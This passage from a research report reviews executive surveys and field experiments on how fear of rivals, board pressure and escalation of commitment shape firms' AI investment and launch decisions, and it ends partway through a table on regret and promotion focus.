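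### Their own jobs

In Dataiku's 2025 survey, 74 percent of CEOs said they could lose their job within two years if they failed to deliver measurable business gains from AI. Dataiku reported a rise to 80 percent in 2026, but it had added four countries to the survey, which may explain part of the increase. Among American CEOs the figure barely changed. *The vast majority of CEOs are fearful of losing their jobs* (Mollman, 2025) put it at 79 percent, and the 2026 figure was 81 percent. The 2026 press release also gives a global figure of 78 percent in the headline and 80 percent in the text, without explaining whether both come from the same question.

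Half of the CEOs in BCG's AI Radar survey said their job stability depended on "getting AI investments and strategy right" by 2026. That question was milder than Dataiku's 2025 question, which was only about failing to deliver gains, and BCG also included smaller companies. Getting a strategy right could include avoiding a disaster, so only the Dataiku answers clearly point to a personal reason to launch AI.

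These answers seem to conflict with BCG's stress survey, which asked CEOs to rate from 0 to 100 how much stress they expected from 11 sources over the next six months. Meeting growth targets averaged 73.8 and managing costs 64.0. AI came ninth, at 40.9, just below maintaining their reputation. If most CEOs think AI could end their careers, one would expect it to rank higher.

The answers are compatible because the job questions are about what would happen if AI went badly. In the spending model's terms, they measure the CEO's personal loss from a failure but not its probability. A CEO can believe they would lose their job if their AI strategy failed, yet feel relaxed because they expect it to succeed. Many do seem to expect success. In AI Radar, 82 percent of CEOs were more optimistic about AI's ability to deliver value than they had been a year earlier. Surveys of this kind cannot show whether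 that optimism is justified.

Another explanation, from *AI Isn't Keeping CEOs Up at Night* (Michelman, 2026), is that boards do not yet hold CEOs to account for AI as they do for growth and costs. Michelman expects this to change as boards start looking for measurable results. That fits March and Shapira's finding that managers' attention follows their targets. But the item in BCG's list was "generating bottom-line value from our AI investment", and a target for that would direct attention to returns. CEOs would then feel more stress about AI but not necessarily think more about the harm it might do.

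### Pressure from boards

Dataiku reports that 62 percent of CEOs said their boards were actively pressing for measurable results from AI, though the same release gives 67 percent elsewhere. In the US, the share rose from 61 percent in 2025 to 72 percent. The change in the mix of countries surveyed doesn't affect this comparison, and if the American sample was again about 200 people, an 11-point rise is slightly more than chance alone would usually produce.

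BCG found much less pressure. Only 28 percent of CEOs sensed high or very high urgency from key stakeholders to get bottom-line value from AI within six months. Company size explains part of the difference, because Dataiku surveyed only companies with revenue above $500 million, and the share in BCG's survey rose to 42 percent among larger companies. The six-month deadline probably explains some of the rest, since a board may press for results without expecting them that soon.

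A board that wants measurable returns isn't necessarily pushing for speed, since it might cancel a weak project or insist on better testing. The best evidence on speed comes from BCG's survey of CEOs and boards, in which 61 percent of CEOs agreed that their board was rushing AI transformation, though only 7 percent agreed strongly. People tend to agree with survey statements, so the true share may be lower. In the stress survey two months earlier, 94 percent of CEOs also said they were generally or fully aligned with their boards. The Next Web's *Most CEOs think their boards are rushing AI* points out that the BCG survey can't show who is right about the pace. A CEO who is moving too slowly may say the board is rushing.

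BCG also suggests that directors who know little about AI push for speed because they fear missing out. The supporting chart covers only directors who described themselves as "uncertain" about their knowledge, who made up 2 percent of the 274 directors, or about five people. The chart splits them 40, 40 and 20 percent, which would be two people, two people and one, so at most two said their company was moving too slowly. The theory may be true, but answers from about five people are very weak evidence for it.

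CEOs estimated that 35 percent of a CEO's performance evaluation depends on consistently meeting goals for AI returns, while directors estimated 27 percent. BCG compares the two groups as a whole, not each CEO with their own board, so some of the gap may reflect differences between companies. If the gap exists within companies, CEOs are responding to more pressure than their boards intend to apply, and a board could reduce that pressure by telling the CEO how much AI counts.

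According to ABA Journal, 95 percent of chief information officers brief their governance boards on the company's AI performance, nearly half of them every month. These briefings could warn boards about risks, but only if they cover incidents and near misses as well as results.

### Whether fear of falling behind outweighs fear of harm

HRD Connect's *AI anxiety takes centre stage* (2025) concluded from the Vistra survey that businesses fear mismanaging AI but fear falling behind even more. The International Accounting Bulletin took the same survey to mean that executives see adopting AI as their greatest risk.

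In its original release, Vistra reports that 50 percent of respondents ranked "AI implementation" as a top business risk, compared with 48 percent for an economic slowdown. The release doesn't specify whether respondents feared that the system might leak data, that the project might fail, or that a rival might finish first. Vistra attributes the anxiety largely to the difficulty of adopting new technology while protecting sensitive data. One of its executives says companies fear being left behind even more, but no published result supports this. The lead over an economic slowdown is also doubtful, since with 251 respondents each figure could be off by about six points through chance.

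The Cisco figure also seems to support the claim, but Cisco published no comparable figure for harm. If it had asked whether CEOs feared a data leak or a lawsuit, more than 65 percent might have said yes.

The 2026 Dataiku survey seems to contradict the claim, but its question compared two ways of investing badly and left out harm. Tech Observer's *78% of Global CEOs Fear AI Failures Could Cost Them Their Jobs* reported that 65 percent of CEOs worried more about committing too early to AI vendors, and 35 percent worried more about under-investing. "Committing too early" is Dataiku's interpretation. In the original release, CEOs chose between over-investing while vendors compete and no leader has emerged, and under-investing while waiting for clear winners. CEOs have good reason to worry about choosing the wrong vendor. In Dataiku's *7 Career-Making AI Decisions for CIOs in 2026* (2026), 74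 percent of chief information officers regretted at least one major choice of AI vendor or platform in the previous 18 months. But buying the wrong software wastes money without harming anyone.

The stress ranking doesn't test the claim either, because its AI item is about returns. A CEO worried about a data leak might have counted that under reputation, and one worried about a rival might have counted that under growth targets.

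The survey by Beasley and colleagues comes closest to a real test because they asked the same people about competitors and about AI as a risk. Respondents could call AI a top-10 risk for their organisation, a top concern outside the top 10, a lesser risk or an unimportant one.

| Group | Respondents | Concerned that competitors use AI better | AI is a top-10 risk | AI is a top-10 risk or another top concern |
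|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 1,735 | 30% | 23% | 46% |
| Finance, insurance and real estate | 377 | 33% | 31% | 54% |
| Services | 441 | 32% | 28% | 51% |
| Manufacturing | 204 | 30% | 15% | 48% |
| Wholesale, distribution and retail | 148 | 27% | 11% | 33% |
| Construction | 63 | 23% | 11% | 30% |
| Transportation | 48 | 21% | 34% | 45% |
| North America | 557 | 22% | 27% | 48% |
| Europe and the UK | 447 | 26% | 21% | 45% |
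| East and Southeast Asia | 133 | 41% | 22% | 56% |
| AI already changing the business model | 453 | 54% | 44% | 69% |

Fear of falling behind is more common than concern about AI risk in most groups under the stricter measure of risk, but less common in all groups under the looser one. Neither cut-off is obviously right, so the survey doesn't show which fear is greater. Some respondents may also have counted the threat from rivals' AI as an AI risk.

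Differences between industries are more informative because they depend less on the choice of cut-off. In finance, the share of organisations that put AI among their top 10 risks is nearly as large as the share that worry about competitors. In manufacturing it is half as large, and in wholesale and retail it is less than half. If stated worries affect spending at all, manufacturers and retailers would probably resist pressure to launch less than banks would. Transportation shows the reverse pattern, but that result is weak because it comes from only 48 respondents.

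The last row shows that the two fears tend to occur together. Organisations that AI has already changed are more concerned about competitors and also more likely to see AI as a major risk. Many executives fear both harm and falling behind, so dividing them into two groups is misleading, and a survey that makes them choose one fear will hide the overlap.

### Why the surveys disagree

Wording explains more of the disagreement than anything else. It can change the answers even to a simple factual question. Almost three quarters of the CEOs in AI Radar called themselves the main decision maker on AI. But when BCG asked another group two months later who sets their organisation's AI strategy, and included the leadership team as a possible answer, 47 percent said the CEO. Wording could affect answers about fear even more.

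An executive's role also matters, though less consistently. CFOs put unpredictable costs first and CEOs put growth first, as March and Shapira's account would predict. People closer to the technology are more doubtful that it works. In Virtualization Review's *Execs Fear Ousting Due to Failed AI Projects* (2025), 73 percent of data leaders believed senior executives underestimate how hard it is to make AI reliable before launch. The data leaders may be right, or they may be defending their own budgets and deadlines.

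Some answers differ clearly by country. The National reports that in the 2026 Dataiku survey, 23 percent of CEOs in the United Arab Emirates said AI was jeopardising their long-term legacy, compared with 10 percent globally. But surveys found opposite results for Asia, so national differences in one survey may disappear or reverse in another with different wording.

The evidence on how executives' views have changed is the weakest, because hardly anyone has asked the same people the same question twice. Dataiku's figures show little change between 2025 and 2026, although the company says CEOs' fears shifted from falling behind to being held accountable. In 2025, most CEOs already thought their jobs depended on AI, and the share who thought a competitor was ahead rose by only two percentage points the next year. Dataiku's chief executive, Florian Douetteau, told Fortune in 2025 that CEOs feared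 going both too slowly and too fast.

### How far to trust the answers

CEOs who answer online surveys may differ from those who ignore them, and a larger sample doesn't correct this. Those who answer may also hide their doubts. Kurt Muehmel, Dataiku's head of AI strategy, told The National there is a feeling that "you can't be the one CEO that's concerned about how it's going." This resembles the herding model, in which a manager who disagrees with everyone else looks less able. If this feeling also affects how CEOs answer surveys, the results will understate their fear of harm.

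Sponsors influence the questions and headlines more than the answers. Cisco sells AI infrastructure, and its headline result is that CEOs fear they are investing too little. Dataiku sells software for governing AI from several vendors, and it reports that CEOs fear depending on the wrong vendor and rank governance as the most important factor in AI success. These results may be accurate, but companies selling other products would have asked about different fears. Results that don't help the sponsor's sales deserve more trust. For example, BCG advises companies on AI, so it had little to gain from finding that most CEOs feel no great urgency about it.

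Results are also more trustworthy when several sponsors reach them with different questions. By that standard, it is fairly safe to conclude that at least half of CEOs at large companies think a serious AI failure would endanger their job, and that many executives feel pressure to move faster than they would like. Besides the CEOs who think their boards are rushing, 59 percent of the CFOs in the Deloitte survey named balancing pressure to deploy AI quickly with managing its risks as a main obstacle to good governance. Deloitte sells advice on governance, but its question mentioned both speed and risk. Neither the claim that executives fear falling behind more than they fear harm nor the opposite claim meets this standard.

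Executives' worries also don't reliably predict what their companies do. In the survey in which 79 percent of CEOs were concerned about legal exposure from agents, 83 percent planned to put agents into full production during 2026. The share confident about deploying agents at scale had fallen from 41 to 31 percent in a year. Many CEOs evidently plan to launch systems they have doubts about. This might be reckless, or they might expect to fix the problems first.

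Reports of delays are closer to actual behaviour, and they suggest that firms sometimes choose caution over speed. In a 2026 Dataiku survey, 51 percent of CEOs said they had delayed AI projects because of regulatory uncertainty, up from 37 percent the year before. Virtualization Review reported that 52 percent of data leaders said they had delayed or blocked AI agents because they could not see how the systems reached their conclusions. An executive who delayed a single project would count in these figures, which don't show how long the delays lasted or how many other projects went ahead on time.

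## Field experiments on how firms respond to rivals' use of AI

To test whether fear of rivals makes companies spend more on AI, economists have told a random selection of firms how many similar firms use AI, then compared their plans with those of firms that were told nothing. Surveys can't isolate the effect of that fear, because companies that worry about competitors also tend to be the ones AI has already changed, and they might have invested anyway.

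Baumann, Cullen and colleagues (2026), in *Innovation without Borders*, report an experiment of this kind with 3,316 firms in twelve EU countries. They added it to a regular survey by the European Central Bank (ECB) and the European Commission in late 2025. Interviewers, mostly by telephone, took a senior executive at each firm through four steps:

1. The executive guessed what percentage of firms of similar size in the same sector and country had invested in AI by June 2025, then made the same guess for Germany, France and Italy.
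2. A random half of the firms heard the actual percentages, which came from an earlier round of the survey.
3. All the firms predicted what percentage of these rivals would invest in AI over the next 12 months.
4. All the firms said what percentage of their own total investment they expected to put into AI over the same period.

Before the second step, the two halves had made almost the same guesses and were about equally likely to use AI, so their later differences can be attributed to the information.

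The "actual" percentages are estimates based on earlier respondents, whom the researchers sorted into 96 groups by country, sector and size. The groups averaged 56 firms, and the smallest had three. *Adoption and investment in AI across the euro area*, by Ferrando, Lamboglia and colleagues, reports that among trading firms with at least 50 employees, 89 percent of those in Belgium had invested in AI, compared with 13 percent in Spain. Part of this gap is probably chance. This uncertainty makes it harder to judge how wrong the firms' guesses were, but the experiment only requires that firms found the figures believable.

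### How many rivals firms think have invested

The average firm guessed that about 16 percent of its domestic rivals had invested in AI, which was 14 percentage points too low. For rivals in Germany, France and Italy, the average guess was 7 points too low. Firms also had little idea how their own country compared with others. Actual investment rates ranged from 20 percent in Greece to 48 percent in Austria, but the average guess in each country was between about 12 and 22 percent. In every country, firms thought Germany, France and Italy were ahead of their own, although six of the twelve countries had higher rates than the average for those three.

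Estimates of the size of the error vary, but all show that firms tend to guess too low. Ferrando and colleagues, who used the same survey, found that about 80 percent of firms guessed too low and that the average error was 18 points. The ECB version of Baumann and colleagues' paper gives 14 points in the main text but more than 20 in the summary. An earlier experiment in Italy, described in *The Innovation Race* (Cullen, Faia and colleagues, 2025), found an average error of 24.6 points for AI and robots combined, with 93 percent of firms guessing too low.

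Executives who judged competitive pressure only by the number of rivals using AI would underestimate it. In the Italian experiment, firms that received no information expected 19 percent of competitors to be using AI or robots by 2027, yet about half of these firms planned to use generative AI themselves by then. The typical firm apparently thought it was ahead of most of its rivals. In the Dataiku surveys, by contrast, most CEOs of large companies thought a competitor had a better AI strategy. Both findings could be right, because an executive can think that few rivals use AI and still worry about the best one.

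A count of rivals that have invested in AI also doesn't show how much they use it. Only 9 percent of the firms in the EU experiment described their own AI use as significant. An executive who hears that 30 percent of similar firms have invested may imagine that all of those firms are running AI agents, when many have only bought a few software subscriptions. Correcting an executive's estimate of how many rivals have invested could therefore lead the executive to overestimate how much those rivals use AI, and to fear falling behind more than the facts justify.

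### How the information changed firms' plans

Firms that heard the figures expected 27.9 percent of their domestic rivals to invest in AI over the next year, while firms that did not hear them expected 23.6 percent. In revising their estimates, firms gave the new information about a third of the weight and their original guess two thirds.

Informed firms also planned to put 10.13 percent of their total investment into AI, compared with 8.33 percent for uninformed firms. That is an increase of 1.8 points, or about a fifth, and a difference that large would occur by chance in fewer than one in a thousand experiments. Firms that had underestimated their domestic rivals raised their planned AI investment, while those that had overestimated them lowered it. Accurate information can therefore reduce competitive pressure as well as increase it, although few firms in this sample had overestimated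 their rivals.

To find out which rivals mattered, Baumann and colleagues compared firms that had made the same mistake about their rivals. In their example, two firms both underestimate their rivals by 10 points. One learns the true figure and raises its estimate by 8 points. It then plans to put a share of its investment into AI that is 6 points higher than the other firm's. Dividing 6 by 8 gives a response of 0.75 points of planned AI investment for each point of change in the firm's estimate.

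The full calculation includes firms with errors of every size and separates beliefs about domestic rivals from beliefs about foreign ones. For each additional percentage point of domestic rivals that a firm expected to invest in AI, it planned to raise AI's share of its own investment by 0.57 percentage points. The estimate for foreign rivals was −0.22, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. These results are consistent with strategic complementarity, in which one firm's investment makes investing more worthwhile for another, but only among firms in the same country.

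Firms respond strongly to domestic rivals. A firm that came to expect ten more of every hundred domestic rivals to invest in AI would move 5.7 percent of its investment budget into AI, about two thirds of what the average uninformed firm had planned to spend on it. This estimate is less certain than the 1.8-point effect because it depends on separating the effects of beliefs about domestic and foreign rivals, which changed together. If beliefs about foreign rivals make no difference, dividing the 1.8-point rise in plans by the 4.3-point rise in expectations gives a response of about 0.42, or 4.2 percent of the budget instead of 5.7 percent.

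Executives might also have named a higher figure to please the interviewer, having just heard that others were investing, but this probably isn't the main explanation. Executives who wanted to please would have had as much reason to react to the figures for Germany, France and Italy, which had no detectable effect.

### Fear of falling behind, or evidence that AI pays

A firm might respond to its rivals because it is afraid of losing customers to them. Or it might infer from so many similar firms investing that AI is more profitable than it had thought. As in the spending model, a firm that fears losing customers to an equally good rival has a reason to cut testing that does not apply to society as a whole. But if AI is more useful than the firm had believed, everyone loses more from delay, so some of the extra hurry is justified.

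Both explanations predict that domestic rivals will matter more than foreign ones, since domestic rivals compete for the same customers and work under similar conditions. Baumann and colleagues therefore checked whether firms responded more strongly where competition was stronger. A monopolist could still learn from other firms, but it would have no rivals to fall behind. The table shows the response to each extra percentage point in the share of domestic rivals expected to invest.

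| Basis of comparison | Firms more exposed to domestic competition | Firms less exposed |
|---|---|---|
| Sales | Smaller firms: 0.835* | Larger firms: 0.430 |
| Market concentration | Less concentrated: 0.803* | More concentrated: 0.418 |
| Type of sector | Hard to trade across borders: 0.680 | Easy to trade: 0.465* |
| Exports | Low: 0.710* | High: 0.490 |

*Less reliable, because the information did not shift beliefs strongly enough in this group.

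All four comparisons favour fear of falling behind as the explanation, but each includes an unreliable estimate. The comparisons also overlap, since small firms usually export less. Small firms may also know less about AI to begin with, and so have more to learn from others. Baumann and colleagues call this evidence suggestive, and a stronger claim would be hard to justify.

In Italy, by contrast, Cullen and colleagues found that firms' plans for robots responded somewhat more in concentrated markets and among firms with high profit margins, where fear of rivals should be weaker. These differences could easily be due to chance. But because even firms with little competition responded, the researchers conclude that fear of falling behind is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

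Under the plan for a German experiment, registered as *Firms' AI Adoption* (Menkhoff, 2024), one group of firms heard about studies that found large productivity gains from generative AI, and another heard how many firms in their industry used AI. *Belief Updating and AI Adoption* (Menkhoff, 2025) reports that firms became more optimistic about AI's effect on productivity. Among those that heard about their industry, firms already using AI cut their prices, which looks like a response to tougher competition. Firms not yet using it became more optimistic about their own business. That fits learning better than fear, because a firm that learned it was falling behind should have become more pessimistic. Firms therefore seem to respond both to competitive pressure and to what they learn from rivals' use of AI, and the balance may depend on whether they have already adopted it.

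### Why the Italian experiment found no clear effect on AI

Cullen and colleagues ran an experiment of nearly the same design with about 3,080 firms in a Bank of Italy survey in spring 2025. The information raised the share of competitors that firms expected to use AI or robots by 2027 from 19.3 to 27.4 percent. The share of firms planning to use robots themselves rose from 37.6 to 44.3 percent. Plans to use AI hardly changed. The share planning to use predictive AI, such as forecasting tools, rose by 2.1 percentage points and the share planning to use generative AI fell by 0.2 points, but neither change was statistically significant.

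This conflicts with the EU experiment less than it seems to. The Italian estimates are imprecise enough to allow for an increase of up to 7.4 points for predictive AI, more than the effect on robots. The Italian firms also said whether they would use AI at all, while those in the EU survey said how much of their investment would go to it. When Baumann and colleagues looked only at whether firms planned any AI investment, they found no significant effect either. Rivals may influence how much a firm spends on AI more than whether it uses AI.

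The Italian firms also received vaguer information. The survey gave them a single figure for rivals using AI, robots or both, so a factory manager who saw a high number could reasonably have attributed it to robots. Cullen and colleagues suggest two further explanations. First, about half the firms already planned to use AI, compared with 38 percent for robots, so fewer were left to persuade. Second, most firms using AI were still experimenting with it, so a rival's adoption may not have seemed urgent. If that is right, the response to rivals should grow as firms move from trials to full use.

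### How managers respond to news of harm

*Managers as Gatekeepers in the Age of AI* (Merritt, Dominski and colleagues, 2025) reports that information about harm can also change plans. The researchers surveyed about 2,000 people in the US and the UK who supervise at least one employee. Each watched a video, about two minutes long, that summarised research on how AI raises productivity, summarised research on how it may displace workers, or gave neutral facts about AI companies.

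The managers then rated from 1 to 5 how likely they were to start using new AI tools in their team, expand current use, slow it down or stop. The researchers combined the answers into an index and measured differences in standard deviations, a unit based on how much answers vary between managers. The video about displacement lowered intended adoption by 0.40 standard deviations and willingness to argue for more AI by 0.44. About two thirds of the managers who saw it scored below the neutral group's average, compared with the half expected if the video had no effect. They also planned to hire less, by about 0.2 standard deviations, so they seem to have become more cautious in general rather than choosing people over machines.

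The productivity video had no significant effect on average, probably because most of the managers already thought well of AI. But it made managers whose teams rarely used AI more willing to argue for it.

After the video, Merritt and colleagues also asked the managers what they thought of AI's benefits and risks. Lower perceived benefits accounted for nearly 40 percent of the fall in intended adoption and higher perceived risks for about 30 percent, with the rest unexplained. These shares are less certain than the overall effect because the researchers randomised the videos but not the beliefs, so something else that changed along with the beliefs could be responsible.

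The effect's size is notable because displacement mainly harms employees, and the executive surveys recorded little concern about harm that doesn't appear in the company's own accounts. The managers may also have responded out of self-interest, since AI could shrink their teams or replace them. Unlike the executives in those surveys, they were recruited through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research, and many were middle managers or supervisors. They answered minutes after the video, and nobody checked whether the effect lasted a week.

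The two experiments used different people, information and measures, so their results don't show that news of harm affects firms more than news about rivals. But they suggest that the two kinds of news have opposite effects. If a company reacts to both, its executives might approve a larger AI budget while the managers who have to install the systems hold back.

### Managers' fear of missing out

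Management researchers have studied the feeling behind these responses more directly, usually under the name "fear of missing out". Gartner, Fink and Maresch (2022), in *The Role of Fear of Missing Out and Experience*, surveyed 514 decision makers at small and medium-sized Austrian firms about new manufacturing technology, particularly 3D printing. They treat the fear as partly a worry about losing one's connection with fellow managers. Decision makers who felt it more strongly were more likely to intend to adopt the technology, though the link was weaker among those who had already used it elsewhere.

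Unlike the experiments, this survey can't show that the fear caused the intention, because a manager with good reasons to buy a 3D printer may also feel anxious about not having one. The finding about experience is easier to apply, and it has a little support in the case of AI. Übellacker (2025), in *Making Sense of AI Limitations*, interviewed seven experts who had helped organisations introduce AI and concluded that running into its limits first-hand made people's expectations more realistic. If so, a small trial could protect a company both by exposing faults in the system and by calming the executives who want to launch it.

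Mari, Mandelli and Algesheimer (2024), in *Fear of Missing Out (FOMO) on Emerging Technology*, used interviews and company documents to study how this fear affects managers' decisions. Managers felt it about their firm's performance, their team's or their own. It influenced their decisions both directly and by inflating their expectations of the technology. An executive with inflated expectations of an AI agent will overestimate what the firm loses with each month of testing, even if no rival is about to launch.

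Mari and colleagues add that the fear does not by itself make a decision biased, and the EU experiment supports this. Firms there had underestimated their rivals, and many raised their AI budgets after learning the real figures. These firms may have felt afraid, but they were responding to a fact they had got wrong. The fear becomes a bias when it is stronger than the real competitive pressure, or when it changes an executive's view of something unrelated to rivals, such as how likely the system is to leak data.

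### What the experiments would need to measure

Most of these results concern plans. An executive who names a higher figure in an interview has committed no money and may later change the plan. The registration of the EU experiment, *Innovation Across Borders* (Baumann, 2025), mentions a follow-up survey and a link to company accounts, but only if feasible. The best evidence on what firms actually do comes from Germany, where Menkhoff followed the firms over time. A year later, firms that had revised their beliefs upward were more likely to have adopted AI, but only if the person who received the information had a lot of authority over decisions.

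None of the experiments measured safeguards. The extra 1.8 percent of investment in the EU experiment could include more testing and monitoring, or none. Because the survey asked about AI's share of total investment, some of the extra money could also come out of other budgets, including cyber security. The omission matters especially for firms that had held back because of concerns about AI. Among firms that made little or no use of AI, Ferrando and colleagues found that 19 percent gave concerns about data, privacy and ethics as a main reason, and 13 percent distrusted AI's results. If such a firm decides to invest after hearing about its rivals, it may have resolved its concerns, or it may be going ahead despite them.

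Baumann and colleagues argue that firms may be investing too little in AI because they underestimate their rivals, and suggest that governments could run campaigns to correct this. The campaigns would be cheap and would probably increase adoption, but nobody has tested whether they would also lead firms to launch with weaker safeguards.

Two more questions in the same survey could test this. After stating their planned AI investment, firms that expect to launch an AI system in the next 12 months would answer:

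- Of every €100 you expect to spend on AI, how much will go to testing, access limits, monitoring and human review?
- Once the system works, how many weeks will you spend testing it or limiting it to a few users before full release?

The survey would need to measure both the planned wait before launch and planned spending on monitoring, because pressure from rivals may affect them differently. The economic models predict that this pressure will shorten the wait but have little effect on the spending. If firms told about rivals' use of AI planned a shorter wait than other firms but the same spending on monitoring, that would be good evidence for the models.

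Informed firms could plan to spend a smaller share of their AI investment on safeguards and still devote more of their total investment to them. Suppose uninformed firms planned to spend €10 of every €100 of AI investment on safeguards. With 8.33 percent of their total investment going to AI, safeguards would take 0.83 percent of the total. Informed firms, with 10.13 percent going to AI, could spend €9 of every €100 on safeguards and still reach 0.91 percent. Below about €8.20, they would be spending a smaller share of total investment on safeguards than uninformed firms. Whether €9 was enough would depend on what the extra AI money bought. A second agent with access to customer accounts, for example, would need its own protection.

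The experiment could also tell some firms how many rivals have invested in AI, some how many rivals test their systems before launch, some both and some neither. Experiments on AI adoption already cover subjects other than rivals. For example, Ehrgott, Hottenrott and Lergetporer (2025), in *Firms' Reactions to Information about Workers' AI Acceptance*, registered a trial that tells managers how willing workers in their sector are to accept AI. If firms copy careful rivals as readily as fast ones, publishing how many firms test their systems would be a cheap way to increase testing. It could also backfire, because a firm that had overestimated how much its rivals test might decide to test less.

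## Escalation of commitment

The field experiments dealt with firms deciding whether to invest in AI. Executives face a different decision when a project is under way and the results are bad. Since the 1970s, psychologists have studied escalation of commitment, the tendency to continue such a project when stopping would be better.

### Staw's experiment

In *Knee-Deep in the Big Muddy* (1976), Barry Staw asked 240 business students to act as a senior finance executive at a company with falling profits. The company had two divisions, consumer products and industrial products.

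1. Half the students chose which division would receive an extra $10 million for research and development. The other half read that a previous executive had made the choice.
2. The story then moved forward five years. Half of each group learned that the chosen division had done well since then and the other one badly. The rest learned the opposite.
3. All the students divided another $20 million between the two divisions.

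The table shows how much they gave, on average, to the division that had received the first investment.

| Who made the first choice | Division did well | Division did badly |
|---|---|---|
| The student | $9.2 million | $13 million |
| A previous executive | $8.4 million | $9.4 million |

A struggling division may need research more than a healthy one does, so giving it $13 million isn't obviously a mistake. The evidence of escalation is the gap of about $3.6 million between the two groups in the last column. Both groups saw the same bad results and differed only in who had made the first choice.

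### Why people persist

Staw attributed escalation to self-justification, in which people who have made a bad choice invest more in it to prove they were right. A related explanation is fear of losing face, since a manager who stops a project admits the mistake in front of colleagues. Executives who think they could lose their jobs over a failed AI effort, as most CEOs in the Dataiku surveys did, have more at stake in that admission than Staw's students had.

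Sunk costs are another explanation. People often let money they have already spent affect a new decision, even though no choice can bring it back. Ronayne, Sgroi and Tuckwell (2020), in *Evaluating the Sunk Cost Effect*, had participants earn a lottery by doing a task, then offered to swap it for a lottery that was clearly better. Most accepted, but 23 percent kept the worse one. People's attachment to things they own explained only about a third of this.

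Managers may also persist because a project is nearly finished. *The psychology of project termination* (Meyer, 2013) describes how finishing a project can replace its original purpose as the goal, and cites researchers who argue that decision makers hide more bad news as the end approaches. This effect is hard to separate from the effect of sunk costs, because a nearly finished project has usually spent most of its budget.

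An alternative to the self-justification explanation of escalation is that people who choose a project like it more. In two experiments reported in *Preference-based escalation*, Schulz-Hardt, Thurow-Kröning and Frey (2009) found that participants who agreed with the first choice but had not made it reinvested about as much as those who had. If preference fully explains escalation, handing a failing AI project to a new manager will help only if the new manager has doubts about it.

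Dustin Sleesman and three colleagues pooled the research in a 2012 meta-analysis. According to *Exploring the determinants of reinvestment decisions* (2023), they found that a preference for the first choice increases escalation, but too little to explain the whole effect of responsibility. They also found no more escalation in studies where participants had made the first decision themselves than in studies that only told them they had. Self-justification does not easily explain this result, because people should feel a stronger need to defend a choice they actually made. The meta-analysis therefore supports an effect of responsibility but does not establish its cause.

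### What replications have found

Attempts to repeat Staw's experiment have had mixed results. Białek, Węgrzyn and Meyers, in Economics and Business Review (2021), gave a Polish translation of the scenario to 365 people, about 50% more than in the original. Participants put more money into whichever division was doing well, regardless of who had chosen it. Neither skill with numbers nor a habit of careful thinking predicted who would escalate. Most of the participants were under 27, and the study left out a step in which Staw's students had justified their first choice in writing. The researchers omitted this step because writing something down also makes it easier to remember, but it may have been what made the students feel responsible.

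*A Replication and Extension of Three Studies Investigating Escalation of Commitment* (2025), a preregistered paper, found partial support for Staw. FORRT's online atlas of replications, in its entry *Knee-deep in the big muddy*, lists one other attempt, with a mixed outcome. Białek and colleagues also describe earlier studies with conflicting results. One found escalation among German participants but not Chinese ones, and another found none in marketing decisions.

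The effect looks more reliable in an experiment with real money. In *Exploring the determinants of reinvestment decisions*, participants played a simplified form of poker against a computer. At each stage they could pay to see another card or quit and keep their remaining money. In some rounds the computer made the first investments for them. Players were more likely to continue if they had made those investments themselves, even after the researchers controlled for whether they had wanted to make them, which goes against the preference explanation. But players who took over from the computer were more likely to quit a good hand too early.

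Together, the replications suggest that responsibility does make people persist, but less strongly and less reliably than Staw's $3.6 million gap implies. Forecasters shouldn't assume that every executive who chose an AI system will persist with it.

### Failing software projects

In experiments during the 1990s, Mark Keil and colleagues described a troubled software project to participants and varied how much of the budget the company had already spent. Participants tended to be more willing to continue the project when more of the money was gone. In a later set of matched experiments in Finland, the Netherlands and Singapore, people who saw less risk in a troubled project were more willing to continue it. An executive who underestimates the danger of an AI system may therefore spend too little on safeguards before launch and also keep the system running too long.

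Software projects may be especially prone to escalation. *A Meta-Analysis Comparing the Sunk Cost Effect for IT and Non-IT Projects* (Wang and Keil, 2007) combined 20 experiments and found a larger sunk cost effect in those about information technology. One plausible reason is that nobody can see how complete a piece of software is, so a manager can keep believing it is nearly ready. In a survey by Keil's team, information systems auditors judged that 30 to 40 percent of real IT projects escalated to some degree. Auditors see a project's whole history, but they also know how it ended, which makes early warnings look clearer than they were.

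### How an earlier mistake affects the next project

Managers dealing with a failing project remember past ones. *How decision failures shape escalation of commitment* (Nickel, Schuhmacher and Kuester, 2026) compares memories of two kinds of error. A commission error is persisting with a project that fails, and an omission error is dropping or passing over a project that would have succeeded.

The first experiment involved 126 managers with authority over new product development. Each played the head of innovation at a car sensor company, which had already spent €15.68 million on a new airbag sensor. Before deciding whether to launch it, the managers read about an earlier product, a brake sensor. A random half read that they had supported its launch and it had failed. The others read that they had advised caution and a competitor had then succeeded with a similar product. Everyone saw the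 same poor forecast for the airbag sensor, including a yearly profit of €250,000 against a target of €500,000. Launching it would cost another €3 million.

The managers rated how likely they were to recommend the funding, on a scale from 1 to 11. Those with a past omission error gave ratings about 1.2 points higher than those with a past commission error. The effect was fairly small, and much of the variation between managers had other causes.

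Every manager in the experiment had made some mistake, so the result could mean that missing an opportunity made managers more persistent or that backing a failure made them more cautious. Earlier research cited by Nickel and colleagues found that people who regretted one escalation escalated less the next time, so caution probably explains at least part of the gap.

In the second experiment, 176 managers made the earlier mistake themselves. They first approved a promising adhesive. They then decided whether to launch a self-repairing concrete, which was a close decision because the project was worth $1.16 million and another company would pay $1.10 million for the technology. Whichever option they chose, they learned that it had been wrong. When they returned to the adhesive, it was worth only $1.17 million, and a buyer was offering $1.8 million. Selling was clearly better, but 64 percent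 recommended continuing.

Managers who had wrongly dropped the concrete favored continuing with the adhesive by 0.7 points more than those who had wrongly launched the concrete. This difference nearly disappears without a statistical adjustment for the managers' appetite for risk and knowledge of the industry. The adjustment is reasonable, because managers who dropped the concrete were probably more cautious to begin with, which would hide an effect. Still, the first experiment is better evidence, because it assigned each manager's mistake at random.

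The second experiment also measured how much regret managers expected to feel if they continued and the project failed (keep regret), and if they stopped a project that would have succeeded (drop regret). Managers' scores for continuing were about 0.5 points lower for each extra point of keep regret and 0.8 points higher for each extra point of drop regret. These links don't prove that regret caused the decisions, because some managers may have reported whichever regret justified the decision they were making.

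On average, the type of earlier mistake did not clearly change either kind of regret. It had a clear effect only among managers with certain motives, which the researchers measured with a questionnaire at the start. People with a strong promotion focus pursue gains and ideals, while those with a strong prevention focus try to avoid losses and meet their obligations.

| Managers | Difference in regret | Implied effect on the 11-point score |
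|---|---|---|
| High promotion focus | 0.66 points more drop regret after an omission error than after a commission error | About 0.5 points more willing to continue |
| Average promotion focus | No clear difference | None detected |
| Low prevention focus | 0.94 points more keep regret after a commission error than after an omission error | About 0.4 points less willing to continue |
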